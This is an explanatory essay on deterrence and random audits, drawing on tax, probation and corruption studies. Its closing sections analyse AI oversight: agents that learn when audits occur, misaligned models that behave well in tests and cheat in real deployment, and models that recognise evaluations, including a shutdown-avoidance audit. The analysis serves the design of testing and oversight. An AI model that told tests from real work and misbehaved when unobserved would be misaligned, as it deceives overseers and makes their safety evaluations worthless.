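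Residual deterrence doesn't need a bluff either. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilme and Garrett (2019) attribute it to the cost of starting enforcement, which may involve hiring specialists, researching an industry and coordinating staff. For example, when the US Federal Trade Commission turned to privacy violations by large companies in the late 2000s, it had to set up a new forensics laboratory. Once an agency has paid these costs, further checks are relatively cheap, so offenders have good reason to be careful just after a publicized success.

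In the shipment example, an overseer that considers only today's shipment checks if more than 20% of agents are cheating. If restarting after a break doubles the cost of a check from 4 to 8, the overseer waits until more than 40% are cheating. Agents who know the inspectors are still active have to be more careful than agents who think inspections have stopped. As time passes without a check, agents become more confident that enforcement has stopped, and violations can rise again.

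### Swift punishment on probation

Kleiman cites HOPE, a probation program that Judge Steven Alm started in Honolulu in 2004, as an example of concentration working in practice. Participants phoned a hotline every weekday morning to learn whether they had a drug test that day. Anyone who failed went to jail promptly, usually for a few days. Under ordinary probation, people could break the rules repeatedly with little consequence and then face years in prison. HOPE randomized the test dates but made punishment for a failed test nearly certain. Alm began with 34 people and expanded the program as he found that the courts could keep up, much as the ticket-writer's zone spreads through the parking lot.

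Angela Hawken and Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomized trial with 493 probationers. Over a year, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive, compared with 46% in the group on ordinary probation. The police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes and 47% of the others.

A larger trial did not reproduce these results. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues assigned about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation, and in 2016 reported no significant overall difference in new arrests. The Honolulu figures are therefore a poor guide to results in other courts. One possible reason for the different outcome is that ordinary probation was already stricter in those places than in Honolulu, which would leave less room for improvement.

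The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* still lists HOPE among its well-documented examples. The think tank argues that punishment deters people who are only slightly tempted to offend when it is certain, so courts can reserve prison and treatment for those who need more. If courts fail to deter the first group, dealing with them leaves less capacity for enforcing the rules consistently. This is another version of the swamping argument, but the larger trial makes HOPE weak support for it.

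Neither trial tested tipping directly. Both assigned individuals to different kinds of probation, so they measured how a person responds to swift and certain punishment. Tipping concerns what happens to a whole group when some members start to comply. Testing it would require assigning entire courts or neighborhoods to a temporary crackdown and measuring violations after the extra staff had left.

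### Firms that redesign their violations

A single firm can also overwhelm an overseer if it keeps changing how it breaks the rules. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its harmful practice. The regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. When penalties are limited, the model has three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognizes it, or redesigns repeatedly.

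Suppose a harmful practice earns a firm 10 a week, the penalty for getting caught is 20, and a redesign costs 30. If the regulator detects the practice with probability *d* each week, a version lasts 1/*d* weeks on average and earns 10/*d*. Ignoring discounting, a redesign pays if 10/*d* is more than the combined redesign cost and penalty of 50, so *d* must be below 0.2. The original version needs no redesign, so it pays if *d* is below 0.5.

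| Weekly chance of detection | What the firm does | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Redesigns every time | 2.6 a year |
| 0.1 | Redesigns every time | 5.2 a year |
| 0.3 | Stops after the first detection | 1 in total |
| 0.6 | Complies from the start | 0 |

Doubling the chance of detection from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the regulator's cases, but the firm still causes harm every week. A regulator that judged its investment by the number of cases would think it had succeeded. As with the third ticket-writer, the extra work does not reduce the harm until the chance of detection crosses a threshold. Jin and colleagues find that too small an investment in AI monitoring also produces more cases without reducing harm, and that the threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesigns cheaper. In the example, halving the cost of a redesign to 15 raises the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.29.

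Human review can be another bottleneck. Suppose reviewers can examine 100 cases a week. If an AI system flags 50 real violations and 50 false alarms, the reviewers can check every flag and confirm all 50 violations. A more sensitive system might flag 80 real violations and 320 false alarms. If the reviewers pick 100 of those 400 flags at random, they will confirm only about 20 violations. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is limited, the precision of the flags, especially the rate of false alarms, matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

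## What random audits do to behaviour: evidence from taxes and public spending

Most of the calculations so far assume that the agent knows the chance of a check, but real taxpayers and officials rarely do. Tax authorities tend not to publicize their audit rates, so people form an impression from their own history, from colleagues and from the news. Deterrence depends on this perceived audit probability. In the shipment example, where cheating stops being worthwhile at a 20% chance of a check, an agent who believes the chance is 10% will cheat even if the overseer opens 30% of boxes, while one who believes it is 40% will be honest even if the overseer opens only 5%.

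The threat of an audit can deter people who are never audited, and being audited can change what people do afterwards. Ordinary audit records are a poor guide to either effect, because authorities mostly audit people they already suspect. Researchers have therefore persuaded authorities to send warning letters to randomly chosen people, or have followed people selected by random audit programs.

### Warning letters in Minnesota and Denmark

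In 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers by letter that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared them with taxpayers who got no letter. On average, the tax paid by low- and middle-income recipients rose from the year before, relative to the comparison group's. The effect was much stronger for people with more opportunity to evade. It was not statistically significant among those who had no self-employment or farm income and did not pay estimated tax (installments on income with no tax withheld).

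People with high incomes did the opposite, and their reported income fell sharply relative to the comparison group. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), an earlier version of the study, suggests that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If a taxpayer and an auditor disagree about a deduction, they might usually settle halfway between their figures. When the auditor argues for a tax of 60, a taxpayer who reported 50 then pays 55, and one who reported 40 pays 50. Someone who expects to bargain therefore has a reason to start low, and the letter made bargaining far more likely. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. Even untested, it shows that the deterrence threshold depends on the assumption that a check simply reveals the truth.

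A larger experiment in Denmark showed that audits hardly matter for most income because employers and banks already report it to the tax authority. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the authority on a sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half alone. The next year it sent letters to some of the employees in the sample, announcing either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one. Both the audits and the letters raised the income that people reported themselves, but neither affected income covered by third-party reporting, meaning income that an employer or bank had already reported.

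As with American wages, a computer flags any mismatch, so the chance of detection is close to 100% whether or not an auditor ever opens the file, and a higher audit rate adds almost nothing. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied British taxpayers who had been picked for random audits. In their working paper, Advani and colleagues compared the errors in the two countries:

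| | Self-employment | Dividends | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: taxpayers found to have underreported | 44.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Denmark: share of income underreported | 14.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| UK: taxpayers found to have underreported | 58.7% | 10.5% | 28.5% |
| UK: share of income underreported | 26.1% | 5.2% | 3.5% |

The British figures cover only people who have to file a return, about a third of taxpayers, who tend to have more complicated tax affairs. More than a quarter of those with wages still reported them incorrectly, but the amounts were small. In Britain, third-party reports seem to have limited the amount people underreported more than the number of people who underreported.

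### What Uruguayan firms made of the odds

Audits mattered more for value-added tax (VAT) in Uruguay, because invoices were on paper and the tax authority could check them only by auditing the firm. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2021), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues tested whether firms calculate as economic theory supposes by sending letters from the authority to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Allingham and Sandmo published the standard theory of tax evasion in 1972, applying Becker's account of crime to taxes.

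In Uruguay a firm caught evading had to pay the missing tax plus a penalty averaging 30.6% of it. For a firm that hides 100 in tax and cares only about average money, evasion is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 30.6*p* = 100 − 130.6*p*

where *p* is the chance that the authority will audit that year's return. Evasion stops paying at about 0.77. The true chance was only 11.7%, so a firm of this kind would hide everything it could. Yet estimates put VAT evasion in Uruguay at about 26%.

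Firms in the main experiment received one of four letters. The basic letter gave general tax information, and the other three each added one message:

| Added message | Rise in VAT payments in the first year, compared with the basic letter |
|---|---|
| The odds of an audit and the size of the penalty | 7.0% |
| Evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit | 7.1% |
| What the government could buy if people evaded less | 5.1% |

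If these firms had been paying 74 of every 100 they owed, a 7% rise would take them to about 79 and close a fifth of the gap. Payments of other taxes rose too, so firms had not simply moved their evasion to those taxes. In the second year, the effects of the two audit messages halved and the effect of the message about public spending disappeared.

The researchers then tested whether the numbers in the letter mattered. For each firm, they took a random sample of 50 similar firms and quoted the audit rate and average penalty in that sample. Every letter was truthful, but because the samples were random, one firm might be quoted an audit rate of 8% and a similar firm 15%. The quoted rates ranged from 2% to 25%, but neither they nor the quoted penalties had a detectable effect on what firms paid. The estimates are precise enough that raising the quoted audit rate by ten percentage points is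 unlikely to have increased payments by more than about 4%.

A firm that cared only about its average payoff would also ignore these differences, since 2% and 25% are both far below 77%, but it would not have paid more after getting the letter. Bergolo and colleagues found a weaker response to the odds than predicted by versions of the theory adjusted to fit the actual evasion rate, for example by adding a sense of duty or a dislike of risk.

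The authority also ran a real lottery among 4,048 high-risk firms. It told half of them that they had a 25% chance of an audit the following year and the other half that they had a 50% chance, and it promised to carry out audits at those rates. Bergolo and colleagues again found no significant difference, and concluded that firms neglect probability. This result is less decisive because their central estimate implies that firms facing the higher odds paid about 5% more VAT, which is large enough to matter but not statistically distinguishable from zero. In Denmark, announcing a certain audit did have a larger effect than announcing a 50% chance of one. People may therefore ignore the difference between 8% and 15% but still respond to the difference between 50% and 100%.

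A survey nine months after the letters went out asked owners how likely an audit was. Those whose letters had not mentioned audits put the chance at 40.7% on average, more than three times the actual rate. Excluding answers of "50%", which many people give when they have no idea, the average was still 31.5%. Their estimates of the penalty were almost exactly right. The researchers suggest that owners overestimated the chance of an audit because audits are memorable, and people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example.

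Firms that had been told the odds of an audit gave a lower average estimate, 35.2%. So the letter raised payments while apparently lowering the perceived audit probability. (The higher payments might themselves have caused the drop, if firms that paid more felt less likely to be audited.) Bergolo and colleagues think the letters worked through fear, which responds to the thought of an audit rather than its likelihood. This fits most of their evidence, although the experiment did not measure fear directly.

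### Whether to announce the odds

An overseer can announce the odds of a check or leave agents to guess. Economists call unknown odds "ambiguity" and known odds "risk". Suppose the shipment example has ten agents and the threshold is still 0.2. Four agents believe the odds of a check are 0.1, three believe 0.25 and three believe 0.4. If the overseer says nothing, the six who believe the odds are above 0.2 are honest.

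A believable announcement of the true odds would persuade all ten to cheat if the odds are 0.1, and to be honest if they are 0.3. An overseer should therefore publish odds that are above the threshold, but is better off being vague when checks are too rare to deter anyone who knows the true odds. Lazear's argument about announcing exam topics depends on the same difference.

In Uruguay, letters warning that evasion doubles the chance of an audit, without giving the chance itself, raised tax payments as much as letters that gave the number. This suggests that an overseer can be vague about the odds without weakening the deterrent. A tax authority with low audit odds could presumably send the vaguer warning and avoid correcting taxpayers' overestimates, which encourage them to pay.

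Laboratory experiments give a more mixed picture. Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992), in *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance*, had students report income in a tax game and varied whether they knew the tax rate, the penalty and the audit rate. Uncertainty made them report more when they got nothing for their taxes, but less when the taxes funded something that benefited the group. One possible reason is that players who want to contribute a fair share find it harder to do so when the rules are unclear. People also differ in their attitudes to unknown odds. In theory, those who dislike them will evade less when the odds are vague, and those who enjoy such a gamble will evade more.

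Vagueness also makes it harder for an overseer to benefit from checking more often. If the authority in the example raised the true odds of a check from 0.1 to 0.3 without telling anyone, the four agents who believe 0.1 would keep cheating until they had seen enough checks to change their minds. And an exaggerated reputation may not last if agents share their experiences. Ten firms with the same accountant, for example, can soon work out that only one of them has been audited in three years.

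### The bomb crater

Most people learn about audits from whether they are audited themselves. If the authority draws names independently each year and everyone knows the odds, being audited this year gives people no information about their chance of an audit next year. If people don't know the odds, being audited should make them expect more audits.

Suppose an agent cheats whenever it puts the yearly chance of an audit below 0.2. It thinks the chance is either 0.05 or 0.25 and considers both equally likely, so its estimate is 0.15. After an audit, it considers the higher figure five times as likely as the lower one, and its estimate rises to 0.22, which gives it reason to be honest. Each year without an audit then lowers the estimate, to 0.21 after one year and 0.19 after three, when the agent goes back to cheating. One audit would therefore deter this agent for about three years.

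Some people instead think an audit makes another one less likely for a while. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a shell was unlikely to land in the same place twice. In the shipment example, an agent that believes the odds drop to 0.05 after a check will expect to gain 7.5 from each violation. If the true odds are still 0.21, it will lose 0.5 on average. The overseer will also lose more than 16 a shipment until the threat of inspection deters the agent again.

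The belief that an audit makes another one less likely soon afterwards is mistaken only if the draws are independent. Nursing-home managers are right to relax after an inspection, because the next one is usually most of a year away. Brazilian towns were exempt from the lottery for a few draws after an audit, so their mayors were safe during that time.

Experiments with students have found that compliance falls immediately after an audit. Advani and colleagues note that the students may also be trying to win back the money they lost in the audit, and that an experiment with actual taxpayers found no such drop. In Uruguay, recently audited firms put their chance of another audit at 63.9%, while other firms put their chance of an audit at 38.1%. This is the opposite of the bomb-crater effect, in which people think another audit is less likely soon after one. The recently audited firms may have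 been right, because the authority aims most of its audits at firms it suspects.

### Five years after a British audit

Random selection removes that problem. From 1998/99 to 2008/09 the UK tax authority picked more than 53,000 returns at random for audit. The yearly chance of a random audit was about 0.04%, compared with 2.8% for an audit based on suspicion, and the authority did not tell people which kind they were getting. Advani and colleagues compared the later returns of people who were selected with those of people who could have been selected but were not. About a third of the planned audits never took place, mostly for lack of staff, and the researchers adjusted for this.

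More than a third of the audited taxpayers had paid too little. The average audit recovered £826 directly, although a few large cases accounted for much of the money. Over the next five years, an audited person also reported about £1,230 more in tax than they otherwise would have. An authority that counted only the money recovered in the audit would miss 60% of the benefit. The effect on reported tax was largest two years after the audited tax year, because many people had already filed their next return before the audit began. It had almost disappeared by the eighth year.

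Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, which counts against the simplest explanation based on fear, that any audit reminds people that the authority is watching. There was no sign of a bomb-crater effect, either in this group or among people whose returns were correct.

Advani and colleagues considered three explanations. If people learned from an audit that penalties were heavier than they had thought, the effect should last indefinitely. If they came to expect more audits, as in the example above, the effect should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. If the audit gave the authority information, the effect should last longest for income that hardly changes from year to year. Once the authority knows a pensioner's true pension, the pensioner can't plausibly report a smaller one next year, whereas a plumber can still report a drop in profits because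 profits vary.

The results favor the information explanation. Six years after its peak, the effect on reported pension income was still at 80% of its highest level, whereas the effects on self-employment and dividend income had almost disappeared within three years. Because different people have different kinds of income, the researchers also looked at taxpayers with two sources. In eight of ten pairings, reported income from the less stable source fell back faster. Chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time if the pairings were independent, but all ten combine the same five sources, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

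Evidence from Norway and the United States is similar. The Norwegian tax administration randomly audited one item in people's returns, and those it found noncompliant reported more accurately for the next six years, even though they paid no penalty. In the United States, where the tax authority tells people that their audit is random, the extra tax over five years was again about one and a half times what the audit recovered.

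Deterrence in the usual sense therefore explains only part of an audit's effect. A taxpayer may be just as willing to cheat after an audit as before, but have fewer ways to do it. An overseer that discarded its inspection records would lose this benefit, even if people still feared its inspections.

### Audits that teach people what auditors miss

An audit can also show taxpayers how much auditors detect. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied the share of undeclared income that an audit detected. Compliance rose after effective audits and fell after ineffective ones. In the shipment example, a 0.3 chance of inspection is enough to deter an agent who thinks inspectors notice every violation. If the agent sees an inspector open a short box and miss the shortage, and concludes that inspectors notice only half of violations,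 the perceived chance of getting caught drops to 0.15, which is too low to deter cheating.

There is some sign of this outside the laboratory. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) examined about 7,500 self-employed Americans. In the first year after an audit that led to an extra tax bill, people reported 64% more taxable income than the researchers estimate they would have without the audit. After an audit that found nothing to collect, they reported about 15% less. The tax authority had chosen these people because their returns looked suspicious, so some of those it cleared may have been evaders who learned that they could get away with it. In Britain, randomly audited people with correct returns did not respond by reporting less, perhaps because most of them really were honest.

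Tight budgets and better automation have pushed the United States tax authority towards auditing by mail. A face-to-face audit costs an average of $6,418 and a mail audit $564, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025). The authority can therefore conduct about eleven mail audits for the cost of one face-to-face audit, which greatly raises the chance that it contacts any given taxpayer. But a letter usually asks about only a few items, and a taxpayer who has hidden something else may be reassured. Most of the evidence on random audits comes from face-to-face audits, so it may overstate the effect of mail audits.

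### Village roads in Indonesia

Researchers can sometimes directly measure how much public money officials steal. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build a road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the money was awarded but before construction began, some villages, chosen at random, were told that they would certainly be audited. All the villages in a subdistrict got the same treatment, because officials might otherwise have worried about auditors visiting a neighbouring village.

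Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent, and built test roads to allow for materials lost in honest construction. The measure did not depend on the auditors, so villages could not improve their results just by keeping tidier accounts.

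The guaranteed audit cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty. That is a large effect, given that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. But almost a fifth of the money still went missing, even though everyone in the villages knew the auditors were coming. Most of what the auditors found was procedural, such as faulty paperwork, and would not have proved theft in court. Even with a guaranteed audit, prosecutions were rare, and the main punishment was having the results read out at a village meeting.

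Officials also gave more of the construction jobs to their own relatives. A relative who does the work for the normal wage creates no discrepancy between the accounts and the finished road, so this was safer than stealing materials. Olken treats the shift as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. Tests with predictable gaps in coverage have the same problem. Choosing villages at random would not solve it, because auditors would also have to check the payroll.

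Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking, through hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on total missing spending. They reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost.

The experiment compared only 4% and 100% chances of an audit. If a 40% chance would have stopped most officials from stealing, a lottery could have achieved nearly the same result with fewer than half the audits. It would have achieved much less if officials respond mainly to certainty.

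### Mayors who have been audited before

Brazil used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit, and some were picked more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared the corruption that auditors found in municipalities that had been audited before with the corruption they found in those that had not. Because the lottery determined which municipalities had an earlier audit, the difference should reflect that audit's effect. The data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian university IDP.

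A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action, such as a prosecution, 20% more likely. Audits could have reduced corruption by helping voters remove corrupt mayors, by discouraging corrupt people from running, or by making mayors fear the consequences. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' choices to separate these explanations, and attributed most of the reduction to fear of consequences other than losing an election. The 8% estimate comes almost directly from the lottery, while the division between causes also depends on the model's assumptions about how politicians think.

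An 8% reduction is modest, and the true figure could be smaller. Avis and colleagues measured corruption through the audit reports, whereas Olken used his own engineers. A mayor who had learned from the first audit what auditors look for could steal in other ways and appear to have reformed. The true figure could also be larger, because towns that had never been audited could see the lottery too. If the program made all mayors more careful, comparing towns would miss that part of its effect.

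### Adaptation over many years

Audits and credible threats of audits changed behavior in all these settings, but the studies followed agents for a limited time under rules that were new to them. The effect of the Uruguayan letters had halved by the second year. Firms may have forgotten the letters, in which case another letter should work as well as the first. Or they may have noticed that no auditor came, in which case another letter will work less well and only real audits will help. Distinguishing these explanations would require sending a second round of letters to a random half of the firms, and nobody has reported doing so.

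The British study followed taxpayers for up to eight years, but it observed only the tax they reported, not the tax they owed. Too few were randomly audited a second time to show whether they had become more honest or had moved their evasion to income the first audit had missed. The Indonesian officials were certain to be audited on a single road. By a third or fourth road, they would know that auditors mostly found fault with paperwork.

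Most of the experiments also changed conditions for only a small share of the population. An accountant has little reason to work out how to get round a letter that a few clients receive once. A permanent change in audit policy would affect every client every year, so accountants could build a business on helping clients avoid it. To test whether deterrence would survive such efforts, an authority could assign whole regions to different audit rates for a decade, then examine a random sample of agents in each region using methods it had not used there before.

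## Keeping the draw hidden from an agent that looks for it

The overseer in the shipment example can announce its odds, and even publish the formula it uses to choose, as long as the agent can't learn the draw before sealing the box. An agent that would benefit from knowing the draw has reason to look for signs of it.

Cryptographers make a similar distinction in Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, apply this principle to random audits of AI agents, treating the draw as the key.

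Telling an AI agent the rule may even help. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave AI models tasks whose tests they could pass without following the specification. A threat of review deterred one model, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped all of them from cheating. Unlike the agents in an inspection game, these models responded more to an instruction than to a threat.

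### What a leak costs

Suppose the agent gets a clue each morning about whether the overseer will check, and the clue is right 60% of the time. If the overseer checks with probability 0.21, a clue that no check is coming lowers the agent's estimate to 0.15. That is below the deterrence threshold of 0.2, so the agent cheats. The overseer can still deter the agent by checking more often, but the required probability rises quickly as the clue becomes more accurate.

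| How often the clue is right | Audit probability needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 100% |

According to Zhu and colleagues, Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* that randomized oversight deters a utility-maximizing agent only if the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts.

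A leak also distorts what the overseer learns. Overseers often use random audits to estimate how common violations are, on the assumption that audited acts resemble the rest. Let *e* be the audit probability, *m*<sub>1</sub> the violation rate among audited acts and *m*<sub>0</sub> the rate among unaudited ones. The true rate is

*e* *m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *e*) *m*<sub>0</sub>

but the audits show only *m*<sub>1</sub>. They therefore understate the truth by

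(1 − *e*)(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)

If the overseer audits 20% of acts, and the agent commits violations in 2% of the audited acts and 10% of the unaudited ones, the violation rate in the audits is 2%, while the overall rate is 8.4%.

If the overseer audited half of all acts, the measured violation rate would still be 2%, but the true rate would be 6%, because the agent would still violate in 10% of unaudited acts. Collecting more data at the same audit rate would only make the overseer more confident in the wrong figure, since the margin of error around the 2% would shrink from about two percentage points with 200 audits to about 0.6 with 2,000.

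Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The error is at most (1 − *e*)*D*, where *D* measures how well the agent could tell audited from unaudited acts using everything it sees before it acts. *D* is 0 if the two look the same and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. Audits give an unbiased estimate against every possible agent only when *D* is 0.

This can happen even if the agent has no motives. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), a position paper, cites Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. The cars had no motives, but regulators who relied on the tests still misjudged their emissions.

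The simplest protection is to make the draw after the agent has acted, as in Colorado's ballot audits. This works for reviewing a payment that has already gone out, but not for stopping a bad one.

### When an agent cannot tell a test from real work

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model can test it first, but can't punish it for bad behavior after release. If the model recognizes the tests, it can behave well until it is released and then do as it likes. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) worked out what changes if the model can't tell whether a task is a test.

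In their main setup, the overseer runs identical copies of the agent on many tasks, and no copy remembers what the others did. They call this imperfect recall. One task may be real and the rest are tests, but they all look the same, so the agent has to use the same probability of behaving well in all of them. The agent may be aligned, meaning that it wants what the overseer wants, or misaligned. In this example, only a real task affects anyone's payoff:

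| | Overseer | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, behaves well | 3 | −1 |
| Deployed, behaves badly | −1 | 1 |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |

If a deployed agent behaves well with probability γ, the overseer gets 3γ − (1 − γ) = 4γ − 1 on average, which is positive when γ is above 1/4. A misaligned agent gets (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, which is positive when γ is below 1/2.

Suppose the overseer runs one test and deploys the agent if it behaves well. A misaligned agent that always behaves badly never passes. One that always behaves well passes but then has to do work it dislikes. Its average payoff is γ(1 − 2γ), which is highest at γ = 1/4, so it fails the test three times out of four. If it has to pass *n* tests in a row, its best choice is

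γ = *n* / (2(*n* + 1))

With three tests, the agent has a 3/8 chance of passing each one and passes all three about 5% of the time. With ten, its chance of passing each one rises to 0.45, but it passes all ten 0.04% of the time. More tests make the agent behave better in each one, but they also give it more chances to fail, so adding tests always lowers its chance of passing them all. Chen and colleagues call this screening.

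The overseer can also discipline a misaligned agent instead of rejecting it. Suppose it runs a very large number of tests and deploys any agent that behaves well in at least 45% of them. A misaligned agent will behave well slightly more than 45% of the time, just enough to pass. It will do the same in real work, because it can't tell the difference, and the overseer will gain about 0.8 on average from using it. If half of all agents are misaligned, the overseer's average payoffs are:

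| Policy | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploy every agent without testing | 1 |
| Deploy only aligned agents (perfect screening) | 1.5 |
| Deploy both kinds, with the cutoff just below 50% (maximum discipline) | 2 |

Discipline does better here because a bad act harms the overseer only a third as much as a good act benefits it. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, deployment would be worthwhile only if the agent behaved well more than 99% of the time, and a misaligned agent with these payoffs would rather not be deployed on those terms. Only screening would then be useful. If half of all agents were misaligned, the overseer would have to run at least five tests, and the agent would have to pass them all, before deploying it made sense.

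### Commitment and a random number of tests

Discipline also requires the overseer to commit to its cutoff. If an agent behaves well in only 40% of the tests, the overseer still gains by deploying it, since 4 × 0.4 − 1 is positive. An agent that expects the overseer to ignore the cutoff has no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the overseer can therefore do no better than perfect screening, which is worth 1.5.

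With these payoffs, it can reach 1.5 with a single test. The misaligned agent behaves well a quarter of the time, so it sometimes passes the test, but its good and bad acts then cancel out exactly for the overseer. This does not help an overseer who cannot accept any bad acts.

An overseer that can't erase the agent's memory can draw the number of tests at random. Suppose every number from zero to nine is equally likely, and the overseer deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test. The agent knows how many tasks it has done, but not whether the next one is real. It gains 1 if it misbehaves in a real task and loses 1 if it behaves well in one. If it misbehaves in the first task, it has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1. If it waits for the second, it has the same chance of gaining 1, but also a one-in-ten chance of losing 1 because the first task was real. It therefore misbehaves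 at once, and the overseer catches it 90% of the time.

Other odds can make the agent behave well in every task but the last. Suppose there are at most four tasks, and the chances that each is the real one are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. The agent then has just enough reason to behave well in the first three and misbehave only in the fourth. It behaves well in the real task 47% of the time, close to the upper limit of 50%. To be safe, the overseer should make the odds rise slightly faster than this.

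Both schemes require the overseer to deploy the agent whenever the draw selects deployment, including at a task where a misaligned agent is certain to misbehave. At the last possible task, the agent knows that the work is real. A suspicious overseer without commitment would refuse to deploy the agent there. The previous task would then become the last possible one, and the same reasoning would apply to it. Chen and colleagues proved that without commitment or memory loss, testing does not benefit the overseer. In the example, the overseer's payoff drops back to 1.

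These results assume the worst case, in which a misaligned agent would rather stay undeployed than be deployed and behave well. If the agent instead preferred being deployed and behaving well, the overseer could get it to behave well almost all the time, with or without commitment.

The model also requires tests that resemble the real task, have no real consequences and are easy to grade. A mathematical proof is easy to grade, but a year-long business plan is hard to simulate and judge. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories might be unethical if such systems turn out to have welfare.

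### Clues about which task is real

Tests never match real work perfectly. Suppose the agent gets a clue in each task about whether it is a test, and the clues in different tasks are independent. Its best plan is to behave well when the clue points to a test, and to misbehave most of the time, or always, when the clue points to real work. Some clues will be wrong, so it will sometimes misbehave in a test. With the payoffs above, Chen and colleagues' formulas give these chances that a misaligned agent passes every test:

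| How often the clue is right | Passes 20 tests | Passes 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | Less than one in a million | Practically never |
| 70% | 0.3% | Practically never |
| 90% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

Screening still works if the overseer runs enough tests. Chen and colleagues proved this for much more general clues, including ones that are related across tests, provided only that every clue the agent could get in real work also appears in tests with a probability that stays above some minimum. To gain from deployment, the agent has to misbehave after at least one clue, and that clue will appear if there are enough tests.

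The condition fails if some sign appears only in real work. Suppose the agent recognizes real work with certainty 60% of the time and otherwise learns nothing. If it misbehaves only when it is certain, it passes every test, however many there are, and its average payoff is still 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With these payoffs, screening stops working once the agent can recognize real work with certainty at least half the time.

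### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, interviewed 25 experts on the future of oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the most advanced models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. In *Loss of Oversight*, a summary of the same work, Taylor (2026) warns that this already threatens the validity of some audits.

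Seven months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might be equally suspicious during real tasks. The overseer needs to compare how often the model suspects a test in each setting.

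Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured this difference more directly. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model plays the user and sets up a situation to test another model. They paired the record of each audit with records of real use and asked a third model, the judge, to pick the real one in each pair. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit as the real one. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

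In 50 audits of programming tasks that tempted the model to cheat, the judge was wrong 4.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code to build its scenarios from, the judge was wrong 32.8% of the time.

As a rough illustration, if these percentages were the accuracy of the agent's clue in Chen and colleagues' model, a misaligned agent would pass 20 tests 39% of the time before the change and 0.14% of the time afterwards. A clue that is equally reliable for tests and real work would pick out the real record in a pair at a rate equal to its accuracy. Even imperfect realism could make testing far more effective. But the judge compared two finished records, while a model under test sees one task in progress. Also, if tests built with the same tool share a flaw, 20 of them may reveal little more than one.

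More serious situations were harder to disguise. In an audit where the model could prevent its own shutdown, using real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. An overseer's tests may therefore be least convincing for the behavior it worries about most.

The same judge rated real conversations containing harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary programming work. A model with that bias might mistake a real emergency for a test and behave as it would in a test. This would help the overseer if the model behaves better in tests, but only while the model keeps making the mistake.

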